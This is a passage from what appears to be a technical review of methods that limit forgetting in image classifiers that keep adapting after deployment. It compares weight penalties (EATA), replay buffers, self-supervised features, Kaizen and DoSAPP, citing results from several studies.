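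With EWC and replay, the model kept the unchanged concepts almost intact but was slow to unlearn the old rule, because both methods protect everything it had learned.

SemReWrite also went through five revisions in a row without a reset. Its preservation accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.4%, and its rewrite accuracy from 89.2% after the first revision to 86.9% after the fifth.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the five-revision test, overall accuracy is lower than both RA and PA at every step, which is impossible if all three use the same images. The old model's RA of 51.6% is also surprisingly high, since a model that follows the old rule should get nearly all of those images wrong. The direction of the trade-off is plausible, but its exact size needs to be confirmed by a second study.

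### A penalty on important weights

EATA adapts EWC to a model that has no labels and no source data. It adds this penalty to the filtered entropy loss:

β Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²

Here θ_i is a weight that adaptation can change, θ_i° is its value in the source model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and ω_i is the weight's importance. To estimate importance, Niu and colleagues use the source model to predict the classes of a small set of unlabelled images that resemble the source data. They then compute the gradient of the cross-entropy on those predictions and average its square for each weight. A large value means a small change in the weight would change the predictions on these images a lot.

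The penalty pulls each weight back towards its source value, and it pulls harder on weights with higher importance. Suppose β = 2,000, the value for ImageNet, and the entropy loss has a constant gradient of 0.02 for each of two weights. A weight with an importance of 0.001 moves 0.005 from its source value before the penalty's gradient cancels the entropy gradient. A weight with an importance of 0.00001 can move 0.5, a hundred times as far.

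Niu and colleagues tested clean ImageNet images after each corruption in ImageNet-C, letting the model go on adapting as it classified them. Without resets, TENT's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images dropped to 0% after the first three corruptions. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed very close to that of a model that had never seen a corruption. (Wang and Ding found much milder damage from TENT on the same benchmark, an average error of 70.9%. The two papers agree closely on its error on the first corruption, and the reason for the later difference isn't clear.)

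The protective penalty barely raised the error on corrupted images. With resets, the average error was 51.9% without the penalty (ETA) and 52.2% with it. With the penalty and no resets, it was 52.0%. In Wang and Ding's tests, ETA's error rose from 52.0% with resets to 56.9% without them, so the penalty seems to prevent most of that increase, as far as results from two papers can be compared.

The method needs a few hundred source-like images, and 300 were enough for stable results. An operator who has none would have to pick them out of the stream using a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs.

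The penalty pulls towards the source model, so it doesn't protect what the model learns later. On PACS, EATA ended with 98.62% on the photographs, a point better than one-step TENT. But on cartoons its accuracy fell from 64.72% during the stream to 62.46% at the end, while TENT's fell by half a point. EWC's results on revised concepts also suggest that if a policy changes, the weights the penalty constrains most may be the ones that need to change.

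### Replay

A replay buffer, a small store of earlier examples, can in principle protect performance on any part of the stream, because the model keeps training on examples from it. Wang and Ding added a buffer of 300 labelled images to EATTA, which drew 32 of them at each step. The table gives the percentage error for a ResNet-50.

| Labels | Buffer | ImageNet-C, continual | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-K |
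|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per batch | No | 53.8 | 51.5 | 64.3 |
| | Yes | 52.7 | 50.8 | 63.3 |
| Three per batch | No | 51.9 | 49.7 | 62.3 |
| | Yes | 50.9 | 48.8 | 61.4 |

The buffer lowers the error by about one point, but the gain is less consistent with fewer labels. At one label per three batches, the buffer lowers the error by 1.3 points on ImageNet-K and raises it by half a point on ImageNet-R.

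These errors are measured on the current stream, so they show that reusing labels helps there. Wang and Ding did not retest the model on clean images or earlier corruptions. The buffer may also be too small to help on that earlier data. At three labels per batch, it fills after 100 batches, or 6,400 images. If it then drops the oldest examples, it holds examples from only the latest one or two corruptions.

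Tang and colleagues varied replay from none to 10% of the earlier data in a setting where new classes arrive in groups. More replay reduced forgetting and raised overall accuracy, but the model learnt the new classes less well. Stored labels can also go out of date. In the revised-concepts study, replay left far more obsolete answers in place than fine-tuning did. An operator who changes a policy would have to relabel or delete the affected examples.

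### Do self-supervised representations forget less?

A self-supervised objective doesn't depend on the current set of classes, so one might expect its features to survive a change of classes better than supervised features. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-supervised learning on data that arrive in stages, reports that they seem to. Studies that compare a network's features before and after further training find that self-supervised features remain very stable.

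The survey gives two explanations. The first is that training on labels discards information. Images of one class converge towards a single point in feature space, which helps the current task but removes details that a later task might need. Self-supervised objectives train the model to represent the images themselves, which keeps more of that detail.

Self-supervised training also tends to end in flatter regions of the loss, where later updates do less harm to performance on earlier data. If the loss near its minimum grows as ½kΔ², where Δ is the change in a weight and k is the curvature, a shift of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss when k is 10 but only 0.02 when k is 1.

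Forgetting is still a problem. Models that learn in stages do worse than models trained on all the data at once, and several studies in the survey found that the gap widens as the number of stages grows.

Protecting the features also limits new learning. Methods that force the new features to match the old ones directly can make it hard for the network to adapt. A common improvement, projected distillation, only requires that a small extra network can map the new features back to the old ones. It adds at least one more forward pass through the network per batch. Penalties on important weights sometimes retain more than other methods, but according to the survey, they do so by reducing new learning.

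Self-supervised training needs more data and more passes over the data than labelled training, and it can be unstable on small datasets. The repeated passes can also make the model overfit a replay buffer. A stream where each image appears once, with a few hundred labels, is close to the worst case for self-supervised training.

### Kaizen: features and classifier together

The survey's evidence concerns representations, which researchers usually evaluate by training a new classifier on them. A deployed model needs a classifier that works throughout deployment, and that classifier can lose accuracy on earlier data even when the representations remain useful.

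Tang and colleagues tested both parts together. They split CIFAR-100 into five groups of 20 classes and presented the groups one after another. Kaizen, their method, trains on the sum of four losses:

- A self-supervised loss on the new images trains the features.
- A distillation loss keeps the features close to those of a frozen copy from the previous stage, through a small extra network.
- Cross-entropy on the new labels trains the classifier. Its gradient stops before the features, so the features don't specialise in the current classes.
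- A second distillation loss keeps the classifier's predictions close to those of the frozen copy.

Kaizen also replays 1% of the earlier data. The comparison includes CaSSLe, which distils only the features, and a version with no distillation. Both train their classifiers on the current images and the same 1% of earlier data.

The table shows results for two of the four self-supervised methods that Tang and colleagues tried. Final accuracy is the average accuracy over all five groups at the end, in per cent. Forward transfer is a model's accuracy on a new group just after learning it, minus the accuracy of a model trained on that group alone. Forgetting and forward transfer are in percentage points.

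| Self-supervised method | Protection | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | None | 20.6 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| | CaSSLe | 24.4 | 70.9 | −1.2 |
| | Kaizen | 40.9 | 39.6 | −21.0 |
| BYOL | None | 19.1 | 79.4 | +0.3 |
| | CaSSLe | 22.6 | 75.8 | +1.0 |
| | Kaizen | 31.3 | 61.0 | −2.8 |

CaSSLe's features are self-supervised and protected against forgetting, yet the complete model still forgets more than 70 points. The classifier is the likely cause, since it is trained on all the data for 20 new classes but only 1% of the data for the old ones. Stable features are therefore little use to a deployed model unless its classifier is also protected.

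Kaizen nearly halves forgetting with MoCo, but scores 21 points lower on each new group than a model trained on that group alone. This explains some of the drop in forgetting, because a model that never learns a group well has less to forget. The trade-off was still worthwhile over five groups, since Kaizen's final accuracy was higher. When Tang and colleagues split the data into 20 groups, Kaizen led for the first ten and then matched CaSSLe or fell below it.

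These results concern new classes, a harsher test than fog or noise, and labels for the current classes were plentiful. They don't show how Kaizen's four losses would balance with a few hundred labels on a stream with fixed classes.

### Letting the unlabelled stream protect older classes

Replay needs storage, and privacy rules may forbid keeping users' images. But the old classes often still appear in a deployed model's unlabelled inputs. *Dual-Phase Continual Learning* (Singh, Aljundi and Belilovsky, 2024) uses those inputs in place of a buffer. Its method, DoSAPP, alternates between two phases on a CLIP model.

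In the first phase, DoSAPP trains a student model on labelled examples of a group of new classes. It changes only about 10% of the weights in one layer of each transformer block, choosing those with the largest gradients on the new data, which limits how much the student forgets. A teacher copy slowly averages in the student's weights, so it remains better at the older classes while the student specialises in the new ones.

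In the second phase, the model is in use and receives unlabelled images from all the classes so far. For each image:

1. The student and the teacher both score every class.
2. DoSAPP takes the prediction of whichever copy gives the higher top score and uses it as the pseudo-label.
3. The student takes one gradient step towards that label, changing only the weights that some earlier labelled session selected.
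4. The teacher moves slightly towards the student.

The teacher should usually supply the label for images of older classes, and the student for images of recent ones. For example, if the student scores a photograph of a heron 0.5 for "crane", a class it has just learnt, and the teacher scores it 0.8 for "heron", the student trains on the label "heron" and recovers some of what the labelled session overwrote. DoSAPP uses each image once and then discards it.

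Active test-time adaptation usually relies on unlabelled updates to handle the drift and on labels to correct mistakes. Here, the model instead learns the new data from labels and uses unlabelled inputs to preserve what it learned earlier. Singh and colleagues report that the second phase significantly reduces forgetting without any stored examples.

The second phase is pseudo-labelling and can fail in the same ways. If the student is confidently wrong about an old class, its score can exceed the teacher's, and the update then reinforces the mistake. The method also depends on old classes continuing to appear in the stream. A class absent for months gets no reinforcement, whereas a replay buffer would still hold examples of it.

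DoSAPP also cannot distinguish a class the model should remember from a rule it should drop. If a policy revision changed the label of a familiar kind of image, the teacher would still tend to predict the old label and could train the student back towards it.
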